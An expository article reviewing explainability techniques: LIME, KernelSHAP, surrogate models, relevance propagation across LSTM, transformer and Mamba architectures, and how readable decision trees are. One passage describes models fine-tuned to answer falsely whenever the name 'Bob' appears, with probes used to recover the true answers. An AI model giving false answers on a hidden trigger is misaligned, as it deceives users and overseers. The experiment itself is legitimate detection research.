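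Krause and colleagues did not let the algorithm add drugs, because one unrelated drug with a large effect could outweigh everything in the original record. This restriction can hide a correct explanation. Suppose the algorithm could likewise remove high income, high debt or a guarantor from a loan application but not add them. Two minimal changes reverse the example applicant's approval. The algorithm would find one, removing both high income and the guarantor, but miss the other, adding high debt.

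### LIME: a linear model around one input

A complicated model may behave almost linearly across a small region, just as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses this idea to explain single outputs. For a text classifier, it works as follows:

1. List the words in the text.
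2. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy the weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Choose a small number of words, such as ten, and fit a linear model g that uses only those words. The fit minimises Σ π × (f − g)², where f is the classifier's output and the sum runs over the copies.

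The weights in g are the explanation. For images, the software greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features LIME should find. On two collections of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

"Why Should I Trust You?" introduced LIME and also tested whether its explanations help people notice a bad model. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to label any animal on a snowy background a wolf. Of 27 participants who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they had seen LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

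Another experiment used a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of these misleading words, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier, but people without machine learning expertise usually picked the better one from the explanations.

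Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of LIME. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful. The chosen pieces may also be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no particular patch of the picture is responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

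### KernelSHAP: estimating Shapley values by regression

LIME's distance weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which weights would make a linear fit satisfy three conditions:

- The features' numbers, added to a baseline, equal the model's output.
- A feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its number does not fall.

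They proved that only Shapley values meet all three conditions, and that a linear fit produces them if each set of s known features, out of M, has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of different sets of that size. Sets in which almost nothing or almost everything is known count most. With ten features, a set with one known feature has 70 times the weight of a set with five.

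KernelSHAP, the method built on this result, picks a set of features and keeps the applicant's values for them. It fills in the other features from a sample of background rows, runs the model and averages the outputs. After doing this for many sets, it fits the weighted linear model.

The loan applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor shows why the regression works. The baseline is 1/2 and the output is 1, so the three features' numbers must add up to 1/2. Every set of one or two known features has the same weight, 1/3. Knowing only the income leaves the average at 1/2, which suggests 0 for income. Knowing only the debt or only the guarantor raises it to 3/4, which suggests 1/4 for each.

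The pairs suggest different numbers. Debt and guarantor together account for the full 1/2, which again leaves 0 for income. Income and guarantor together account for nothing, which leaves 1/2 for debt. Income and debt together account for the full 1/2, which leaves 0 for the guarantor. No set of numbers can match all these values, so the least-squares fit takes the midpoint for each feature:

| Feature | Suggested when known alone | Suggested by the other two | Fitted value |
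|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Guarantor | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

These are exactly the Shapley values that the white-box calculation gave. The black-box calculation needed only the model's outputs, but it covered every set of features. With more features, KernelSHAP has to sample the sets, and its results become estimates. Regression uses the sample efficiently because each run helps to estimate every feature's value. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that regression was much more accurate on non-linear models than averaging over a sample of orders.

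KernelSHAP's background rows are a weak point. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how the method combines the explained case with other people's data, which may produce unrealistic combinations.

### Surrogate trees and rule lists

LIME and KernelSHAP explain one output at a time. To explain the model as a whole, an analyst can train a readable surrogate on its outputs. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) estimates how the features are distributed in the training data, draws artificial cases from that distribution, runs the model to label each case, and trains a list of if-then rules on the labelled cases. The artificial cases make up for a shortage of real data and let the surrogate be trained on the model's outputs for inputs outside the training set.

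Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rule list R gives the same label as the model F:

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ [F(x) = R(x)],

where the bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The true outcome plays no part in this measure, so a surrogate has to copy the model's mistakes to score well. Ming and colleagues extracted rules from neural networks and support vector machines on seven datasets, with average fidelities between 86.8% and 97.9%. On a bank's marketing data, fidelity fell from 96.4% for a network with one hidden layer to 89.1% for one with four. Their display also gives a separate fidelity for each rule, so a reader can see which parts of the surrogate to distrust.

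A larger surrogate can be more faithful. In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) trained trees to imitate a neural network on credit data from FICO. A tree with 101 nodes agreed with the network on 94.2% of cases, but full agreement took 325 nodes, which may be too many for anyone to read. Full agreement on a fixed set of cases is also limited evidence of faithfulness, because a deep enough tree can memorise almost any list of labels. A fairer test uses cases that were not in the tree's training data.

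Software can now build surrogates with little human effort. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates for 32 clinical models by running the clinical models on inputs it chose, typically in about 16 minutes. The surrogates' predictions differed from the originals' by an average of 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p). For a patient whose risk is near 50%, that is about 3 percentage points. The fit was worst for neural networks, at 0.269, or about 7 points.

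### What the explanations revealed in a hospital's data

The 2017 study by Krause and colleagues shows what black-box explanation can achieve in practice. A medical centre in New York wanted to predict early which emergency patients it would admit, because preparing a bed takes about two hours. The data covered 5,980 patients, 28% of whom were admitted. Each patient's record had 398 yes/no features, one for each medication.

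The team trained four kinds of model on 1,196 of the patients and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Test AUC |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, which treats the drugs as independent of one another within each outcome | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 |
| Random forest | 0.79 |
| Neural network | 0.80 |

The smallest-change method works on all four models. The team focused on the neural network, computed an explanation for every patient, and grouped patients who had the same explanation. This showed which drugs the model relied on and how often it was wrong in each group.

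The most common explanation was sodium chloride, the salt solution in an intravenous drip, and many of the predictions with that explanation were wrong. The network predicted that patients who received only the drip would go home and those who also received certain other drugs would be admitted. Doctors use the drip both to hydrate patients and to deliver other medicines, so receiving it is weak evidence of how ill someone is. The team concluded that the data lacked the information needed to predict these cases well.

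They therefore collected a larger dataset of 154,580 patients that also included diagnoses. The best test AUC from medications alone was only 0.68. The explanations showed that the problem was the 62,776 patients, about half the test set, who had no recorded medication. The network predicted that all of them would go home, but the hospital had admitted 11,394 of them. The team suspected a recording error. The first dataset had included no such patients, and removing them from the second raised the AUC to 0.80.

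Adding the diagnoses instead raised the AUC to 0.88, but the explanations then consisted almost entirely of diagnoses. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so this information would arrive too late for the model to save any time. Krause and colleagues judged the less accurate model, which used only medications, more useful.

The study supports using one explanation method for every model more strongly than it supports keeping the most accurate model. Logistic regression scored only 0.01 below the neural network on the first dataset and matched it at 0.88 on the second once diagnoses were included. Someone reading the logistic regression's weights might also have noticed that diagnoses dominated, but the team did not make that comparison. The method also works only with yes/no features that people understand and with models that have two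 possible outputs.

### Whether matching outputs means matching reasons

Rudin objects that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features, as ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have done with race. ProPublica had to work from recorded scores, but someone able to run COMPAS could change a defendant's race, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the score changed. Such queries can expose a surrogate that relies on different features, because the surrogate and the original will respond differently to the same change.

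If two models agree on every possible input, as the seven-node and eleven-node loan trees do, they also respond identically to every change in the input. Surrogates are dangerous when they agree with the original on the cases someone checked but differ on others.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this divergence among eleven language models answering yes/no questions about short passages. They compared how strongly each pair of models favoured "yes", then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the two models' answers. For the median pair, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of the deletions on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. Nobody had trained these models to imitate one another, so a purpose-built surrogate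 might do better, but the result still supports Rudin's warning about inferring similar reasons from similar outputs. The researchers measured the effects of deletions on closed models using only the probabilities that their providers disclose. Where that is possible, an analyst can study the original model directly instead of using a surrogate.

A local surrogate can fit poorly near the input it is meant to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, chose 50 inputs about which a neural network was almost undecided and fitted a logistic regression to random points around each one. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over all the points but 0.109 among those closest to the input. Only about 4% of the points were that close, so they had little influence on the fit or the overall score. LIME weights nearby points more heavily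 to prevent this, but the weighting works only if the neighbourhood is narrow enough. Burger recommends checking fidelity near the input separately.

Researchers can test an explanation method more directly by applying it to a model whose workings they know. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports such a test on a readable model with exact feature importances. KernelSHAP put about 86% of feature pairs in the correct order with 25 samples and about 94% with 500. LIME stayed at about 81% however many samples it used, and its ten most important features included only about six of the true ten. KernelSHAP's errors therefore came largely from too little sampling, while LIME's came from the method itself. LIME did much better in its original tests, with 90% recall, but those tests measured only whether it could find the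 few features that a model used, which is easier than ranking many features correctly.

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, used neural networks that had learned logical formulas perfectly. They scored each explanation by its divergence from the correct answer, where 0 is a perfect match. On ten-variable formulas that included operations such as "one or the other but not both", their own black-box method, B-ReX, scored 0.072, while KernelSHAP scored 0.303.

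Part of this gap arises because Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues score answers against each feature's responsibility, which B-ReX estimates and KernelSHAP does not. A feature's responsibility is 1/(k + 1) if k other features must change before changing this one alters the output. In the loan example, raising the debt is enough to reverse the approval, so debt has responsibility 1. Removing the high income reverses it only if the guarantor is removed too, so income and the guarantor each have responsibility 1/2. Income's exact Shapley value is 0, so even a perfect Shapley calculation would get a lower score on this test. The result shows that queries can recover responsibility accurately, and that people who use Shapley values to judge responsibility will sometimes be misled.

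An explanation can also correctly identify the features a model relies on even when those features don't cause the outcome. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) tested LIME's explanations of a random forest on artificial data with three informative features and seven redundant ones. When there was little noise, the explanations matched the forest's own ranking of the features much better than they matched the three informative ones, because the forest relied more on the redundant features. The explanations are correct for an auditor who wants to know what the forest does, but they would mislead a scientist looking for the causes of an outcome.

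A surrogate with high fidelity to a model can still miss what makes that model good. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely matched a neural network but lost its advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. An analyst who wants to know why a network outperforms a linear model should therefore test the surrogate against real outcomes as well as against the network.

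## Why white-box techniques must be redesigned for new kinds of model

A white-box technique calculates an explanation from particular parts of a model, such as its weights or its splits. It can't be applied to a model that lacks those parts. If another kind of model has the same parts but combines them differently, the calculation may still run but give a misleading result.

A coefficient gives one feature's effect on the output only in a linear model, and a path from root to leaf exists only in a tree. TreeSHAP adds up results over a tree's leaves, so it doesn't work on a neural network, which has no leaves. Suppose the lender trained a network to give the same eight answers as the loan tree. The table of outputs would stay the same, and so would any Shapley values calculated from it, but the lender would need a new white-box technique to calculate those values from the network's internals.

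The failures are less obvious among neural networks. All neural networks have weights and activations, but designers keep finding new ways to combine them. For example, researchers have redesigned layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for one architecture after another and tested many of the changes.

### The basic rule of relevance propagation

LRP explains one output by working backwards through the network. It starts with the output's value, which it calls relevance, and divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If unit j adds up inputs xᵢ multiplied by weights wᵢⱼ, so that zⱼ = Σ xᵢwᵢⱼ, then input i receives

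Rⱼ × xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j.

A unit with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2 has contributions of 6 and −2, so z is 4. If the unit has a relevance of 2, the first input receives 2 × 6/4 = 3 and the second receives 2 × (−2)/4 = −1. The second input's relevance is negative because it reduced z. The two shares add up to the unit's relevance of 2, a property called conservation. If conservation holds at every step, the relevances of the input features add up to the network's output.

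The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.99, the same relevance of 2 would split into 1,200 and −1,198. Software therefore adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which absorbs a little relevance. Constant terms in the sum also absorb some. An activation function applied to a single number passes all its relevance back to that number, so no division is needed. These rules are enough for a simple image classifier made of weighted sums and activation functions.

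### Gates in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. One common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), controls this flow with gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal. If the signal is 8 and the gate is 0.5, the product is 4, and the basic rule can't divide it because a product has no separate contributions. Setting either factor to 0 would make the product 0, so each could be credited with the whole 4, but that would double the total relevance.

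When a gate multiplies a signal, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The rationale is that the gate has already had its effect, since it helps determine how large the product is and therefore how much relevance the product receives from the layers above. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) adds a mathematical justification, which compares the actual input with the nearest point at which the product would be zero. The gate's function never quite reaches 0, so the product can be zero only if the signal is. The signal therefore accounts for the whole difference.

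The 2017 study tested the rule on an LSTM that rated sentences from film reviews. Across 2,210 sentences, the ten words with the highest relevance for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous". An older method, which squares the output's gradient (its rate of change with respect to each input), put "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully" in its top ten. Squaring removes the sign, so that method cannot separate words that count for a rating from words that count against it. The comparison favours LRP but provides little evidence about the gate rule itself. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) addresses the rule more directly, citing earlier work that suggests LRP performs poorly on LSTMs when the gates also receive relevance.

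Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, changing the LSTM's gates and connections to make it easier to explain. Only someone who can still choose the model can do this.

### Attention and normalisation in transformers

Most current language models are transformers. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that the original LRP, developed for images, does not apply directly to transformers. One obstacle is attention. An attention layer compares each token (a word or part of a word) with other tokens, uses a function called softmax to convert the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum of values computed from those tokens. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two computed quantities, as a gate does. The other obstacle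 is normalisation, which divides each activation by a measure of how large or spread out the activations are.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that conservation failed in attention and normalisation. For attention, it treated the weights as constants while computing the explanation, which makes the layer an ordinary weighted sum to which the basic rule applies. The divisor in normalisation can be held constant in the same way. With the attention weights fixed, however, no relevance reaches the comparison scores, so the explanation cannot show why the layer gave one token more weight than another. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions also used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the layers between them.

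*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the whole attention layer. It divides relevance equally between the weights and the values, and adds a separate rule for softmax. Even when every comparison score is zero, softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. The new rule assigns the relevance of that part to a hidden constant. For normalisation, the paper keeps the 2022 remedy and derives it mathematically, because the usual linear approximation, taken at the actual input, would have assigned nearly all the relevance to its constant term.

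To test the explanations, Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input with neutral values. If an explanation is right, the model's confidence should fall quickly when the parts ranked most relevant are replaced first, and slowly when those ranked least relevant are replaced first. The score is the area between the two confidence curves. For models that answer questions about a passage, they instead counted how often the token ranked most relevant lay inside the correct answer.

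| Model and task | Measure | 2022 rules | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | area | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, next word in Wikipedia | area | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, image labels | area | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | share correct | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, questions | share correct | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The large gain on images came from a variant of the basic rule that Achtibat and colleagues also used, not from the attention rules. The variant reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions, and adding it to the 2022 rules raised those rules' score to 6.06.

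Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. A small router network selects which subnetworks process each token and weights their outputs, again using softmax. Its other layers also multiply computed quantities together, so the 2022 rules could fail in more places than in Flan-T5-XL, where the gain was only 0.03. But those rules were a weak baseline on Mixtral. A method that combines attention weights with gradients had already reached 0.91. AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and records the effect on the output, matched the full extent of the answer better than AttnLRP, with an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72.

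AttnLRP was also incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) classes LRP as a model-specific technique and redesigns it further. Transformers need positional encoding, which is extra information about where each token stands in the text. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored this component, which violates conservation and loses any part of the explanation that concerns position.

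### State-space models

A state-space model reads a sequence step by step, as a recurrent network does, and keeps a running state h:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, and yₜ = Cₜhₜ,

where xₜ is the input at step t and yₜ is the output. In Mamba, the best-known recent design, A, B and C themselves depend on the input, which lets the model keep some information and discard the rest. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, looked for the components in which relevance failed to add up. They found three:

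- **The state-space equations.** Relevance leaks into A, B and C because they depend on the input. MambaLRP holds them constant.
- **The activation function.** Mamba uses y = x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. MambaLRP holds σ(x) constant.
- **The output gate.** Mamba multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input, which doubles the relevance. For y = x × x at x = 3, the output is 9, but the gradient is 6 and the gradient times the input is 18. MambaLRP holds half of the product constant, which restores the 9.

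On an image model, the redesigned method, MambaLRP, scored 4.715 on the same kind of area score, compared with 2.548 for a direct transfer of LRP. On text, the gain ranged from about 4% in one comparison to 76% in another. In one picture, MambaLRP revealed that a Chinese watermark had influenced the model's label. Other methods missed the watermark or showed only part of it.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then removed one new rule at a time. The score on images was 4.618 without the rule for the activation function, 4.022 without the rule for the gate, and 0.144 without the rule for the state-space equations. The last score is far below the direct transfer's 2.548, so a partial redesign can apparently do worse than a direct transfer.

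Multiplication caused trouble in all three architectures, but the researchers did not settle on one way to handle it:

| Product | Source | Share for the gate, weight or parameter | Share for the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM gate × signal | Arras and colleagues | none | all |
| Attention weight × value | *XAI for Transformers* | none | all |
| Attention weight × value | Achtibat and colleagues | half | half |
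| Mamba parameter × state or input | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | none | all |
| Mamba output gate × signal | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | half | half |

All these rules conserve relevance at the multiplication, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. For Mamba's output gate, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried assigning all the relevance to one factor, as the LSTM rule does, and found that splitting it equally worked better. Anyone applying these rules to a new architecture therefore has to work out what each product does and then test the chosen rule.

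### One rule for each basic operation

Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, argue that much of this redesign is avoidable. Earlier software attaches rules to whole layers, so it needs new rules as engineers invent new layers. AttnLRP's library needs a modified copy of every model it supports. But all these layers are built from a limited set of basic operations, such as adding, multiplying and reshaping arrays of numbers, and Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 of them. In fifteen networks, including Mamba, transformers and image classifiers, the rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in the computation.

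Training software records each operation so that it can compute gradients, but it stores only the values that gradients require. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both a and b, so the software doesn't keep either number, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. The new program postpones this step, continues backwards through the recorded operations until it can recover a and b, and then divides the relevance.

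The general version performed about as well as the specialised ones. It tied with AttnLRP on a vision transformer, at 1.46, and scored 1.77 against 1.69 for an older LRP library on an image classifier. This is good evidence that LRP no longer needs new software for every model, but weaker evidence that it no longer needs new rules. Coverage means only that a rule exists for each step, and Lee and Millan Arias measured faithfulness on four models, none of them recurrent or state-space. For the vision transformer, they adjusted their settings to imitate AttnLRP, including its treatment of attention. A list of operations has one entry for multiplication, but the architectures above needed at least two rules for it.

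### Techniques that carry over

Some white-box techniques need only a model's gradients, which training software already computes. Gradients exist for any differentiable network, meaning one whose output changes smoothly enough for software to compute its rate of change. They don't help with a decision tree, whose output is flat except for sudden jumps at the splits. Gradient-based techniques are also less accurate than specialised rules such as MambaLRP and AttnLRP. On the Mamba image model, multiplying the gradient by the input scored −0.018, no better than a random ranking. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 1.217, far below MambaLRP's 4.715. On Llama 2's film reviews, the same two methods scored 0.12 and 1.23, compared with AttnLRP's 2.50. The teams that developed the specialised rules ran these comparisons, but the gaps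 are wide.

Other techniques measure or change activations without following the calculation that produced them. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three such techniques, all designed for transformers, on two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Here the pattern was the average difference in activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. Steering worked on both recurrent designs, though often more weakly than on transformers. In Mamba it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size.

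The tuned lens translates the activations at a middle layer into a prediction of the next word. It also worked on Mamba and RWKV, and its predictions improved with depth, as they do in transformers. Paulo and colleagues explain that the lens requires only that each layer add an update to a running total, a feature both models share with transformers. At Mamba's earliest layers, however, the lens returned the input words, because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read words in and to write them out.

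The third tool was the probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". A logistic regression probe recovered the true answers with an average AUC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer.

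These tools need refitting but not redesign. Researchers must train a new probe or lens for each model, just as they must train new sparse autoencoders, but the procedure stays the same. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit-based methods, which trace how components work together to produce an output. Those methods are less likely to transfer unchanged because they refer to specific parts of the architecture.

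### When black-box tools need redesign

In 2016, Krause and colleagues considered independence from the training method the most attractive property of black-box explanation. The model can change freely, but a black-box tool must still alter inputs and compare outputs, and both steps depend on the data. For example, LIME deletes words from a text but greys out patches of an image, because someone had to define "removing" a feature for each type of data.

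The 2017 hospital tool handles only yes/no features and two possible outputs. Its algorithm removes a drug by changing a 1 to a 0, but it can't remove a blood pressure reading this way, because a 0 would mean that the patient had no blood pressure. Krause and colleagues also limit the tool to sparse data, in which nearly every entry is 0, so the algorithm has few features to try removing. The tool allows only two outputs because it defines an explanation as a change that flips the label. With three or more labels, the designer would have to decide whether a change to any other label counts or only a change to a particular one.

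Krause and colleagues add that they could extend the algorithm to other kinds of data but would have to redesign the displays, which use one colour for each of the two predictions and a grid of filled or empty cells. The features must also be ones that people understand, which rules out raw image pixels and audio samples. The group's earlier tools also depend on the type of data. Prospector's sliders suit numerical values, while Class Signatures, another tool from 2016, groups patients by their yes/no features and shows how common each medication is in each group.

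A black-box method that runs on every model may still be unreliable on some. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) reports that occlusion, which removes part of the input and measures the change in the output, gave inconsistent results for an LSTM with a single hidden unit on a simple task.

Different changes to the lender's system affect different explanation techniques. If the lender retrains its tree on new data or replaces it with a larger one, TreeSHAP still works. If it switches to a neural network, TreeSHAP no longer applies, but KernelSHAP does. If it starts recording income in euros instead of as high or low, TreeSHAP still works because a tree can split at any threshold, but a tool like the hospital's needs a new definition of removal. Adding a third outcome, such as "refer to a manager", would also break that tool, whereas LRP can start from the score of whichever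 outcome the lender wants to explain. LRP also stays the same if the lender retrains the network or adds layers, but a new way of multiplying or normalising activations requires a new rule and a test that the rule works.

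## How large a decision tree people can read

TreeSHAP still works if the lender's decision tree grows from seven nodes to several hundred, but a person can no longer take in the tree at a glance. Large trees run out of drawing space, and people make mistakes reading even trees that fit easily on a screen.

### What a drawing has to show

People usually draw a decision tree as a node-link diagram, with a mark for each node and a line from each node to its children. To follow one case, a reader needs the feature and threshold at each internal node and the answer at the leaf. To judge how far to trust the answer, the reader also needs the number of training cases that reached the leaf and their mix of classes.

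Kovalerchuk, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Decision Tree Creation and Enhancement with Complete Visualization for Explainable Modeling*, trained a tree on 349 breast tumour samples, using cell measurements scored from 1 to 10. One "benign" leaf holds 200 training cases, all benign. One "malignant" leaf holds 116 cases, 109 of them malignant, while another holds only six, four of them malignant. The sample they trace through the tree as an example ends at the six-case leaf. A drawing that showed only the labels would make that prediction look as reliable as one from the 116-case leaf.

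Kovalerchuk and colleagues add that ordinary drawings don't show how close a case lies to each threshold, even though a small change in a threshold can reverse the answer for a borderline case. They instead draw each feature as a line that bends at the threshold, so a case's position on the line shows how far it is from the threshold.

All this information takes up space. BaobabView (van den Elzen and van Wijk, 2011), a tool for building and analysing decision trees, can put most of it inside the nodes. Each node can hold the condition that leads to it, a bar showing the class mix, a chart of the feature's values coloured by class, and a movable line at the threshold with the number of cases on either side.

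### When the screen runs out of pixels

A complete tree with d levels of yes/no splits has 2ᵈ leaves and 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. If the leaves stand side by side on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, each gets 1,920 / 2ᵈ pixels:

| Levels of splits | Nodes | Leaves | Pixels per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 63 | 32 | 60 |
| 6 | 127 | 64 | 30 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 512 | 3.75 |

At about 7 pixels per letter, the word "decline" is 49 pixels wide. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, it fits in each leaf of a tree with five levels but not one with six. With nine levels, each leaf is narrower than a single letter. Giving each of the 512 leaves 120 pixels would take 61,440 pixels, or 32 screens side by side.

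Turning the tree on its side helps a little, because text is wider than it is tall. If each line of text takes 15 pixels, a screen 1,080 pixels high has room for 72 leaves, which is enough for six levels. Real trees are often lopsided and have fewer leaves than a complete tree of the same depth. But each full level added doubles the number of leaves, so even a better layout or a larger screen soon fills up.

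### Mistakes on trees that fit on the screen

A large tree would be hard to read even with unlimited space. A reader has to remember nine conditions to say which applicants reach a leaf after nine splits. To describe all the applicants the model declines, the reader has to find every "decline" leaf, often in distant branches, and combine the paths.

Readers can also miss repeated subtrees. The eleven-node version of the loan tree, which tests for a guarantor first, has the same debt test, with the same two outcomes, on both sides of the root. A reader has to notice this repetition to see that the guarantor makes no difference when income is high.

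Repetition can make a simple policy look complicated. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets both conditions in at least one of k pairs, such as a high income with low debt, or a steady job with a large deposit. That takes k short rules. A tree that tests one pair after another needs far more space. A pair can fail at either of its two conditions, and after each failure the tree has to test all the remaining pairs. The number of leaves is therefore

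L(k) = 1 + 2 × L(k − 1), with L(0) = 1,

which gives 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Five pairs need only five rules, but this tree has 63 leaves.

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) measured how well people read small trees. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish. The participants were researchers, university staff and students in computing. Sixty-nine people answered the classification questions, and 52 of them completed the whole 98-question survey.

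| Task | Mean time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change for the animal to get a different class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of a minority within a class, such as birds that don't fly | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The second task took longer partly because it needed more mouse clicks. The low score on the last task is more informative, because more than a quarter of the answers were wrong although even an 11-leaf tree has about 175 pixels per leaf on a 1,920-pixel screen. Data-mining experts got 89% of these questions right, compared with 64% for students.

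Piltaver and colleagues also varied the number of leaves and the depth of the deepest leaf that a reader needed to answer the question. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. Adding leaves had a weaker effect, and only when the question was not trivial. The number of leaves mattered more in tasks that required people to search more of the tree.

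When participants rated whole trees, however, the number of leaves mattered most. Its correlation with the average difficulty rating was 0.97 across eleven trees, compared with 0.57 for depth. More than 90% of participants found a tree with four leaves easier to understand than one with ten.

The right size limit depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant who asks about one decision needs only one path, so even a tree with 1,023 nodes may require reading only nine tests. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats any group unusually has to check all 512 leaves of that tree. The study by Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with at most 11 leaves and used familiar animals, so it doesn't show at what size most readers fail. They warn against extending the results to large trees.

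### Pruning the tree or hiding parts of it

Pruning removes branches that add little accuracy. To demonstrate it in the BaobabView software, van den Elzen and van Wijk built a tree that classifies 2,310 small image patches into seven types, such as grass, sky and brick. They chose the first ten splits themselves, let the software grow one difficult branch, and then pruned the tree using a separate set of cases.

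Their tree had 29 nodes, used 6 of the 19 features, and scored 93.2% on the evaluation set. A tree built by a standard algorithm had 75 nodes, used 12 features, and scored 94.5%. The evaluation set was 30% of the data, or 693 patches, so the larger tree classified about nine more patches correctly. If every split has two branches, the smaller tree has 15 leaves and the larger has 38. On the 1,920-pixel screen, that allows 128 pixels per leaf for the smaller tree and about 51 for the larger.

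For many purposes, nine errors in 693 would be acceptable given how much smaller the tree is. But the comparison doesn't show that people prune better than software, because the algorithm ran with its default pruning settings, and stricter settings might also have produced a small tree. The result also comes from one dataset and from the people who designed the tool.

Collapsing a tree hides most of its nodes without removing them. Heer and Card's *DOITrees Revisited* describes a browser for very large trees and demonstrates it on a web directory with more than 600,000 categories. The browser hides nodes because shrinking a large tree to fit the screen eventually makes it illegible.

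The browser gives each node an interest score. The node the user clicks and all its ancestors score 0, and the score falls by one for each link away from them. The browser hides nodes that score below a threshold and uses a symbol to show how large each hidden branch is. If the threshold is −1 and the user clicks a leaf of the complete nine-level tree, the screen shows the ten nodes on the path from the root to that leaf and the nine nodes that branch off the path, and hides the other 1,004.

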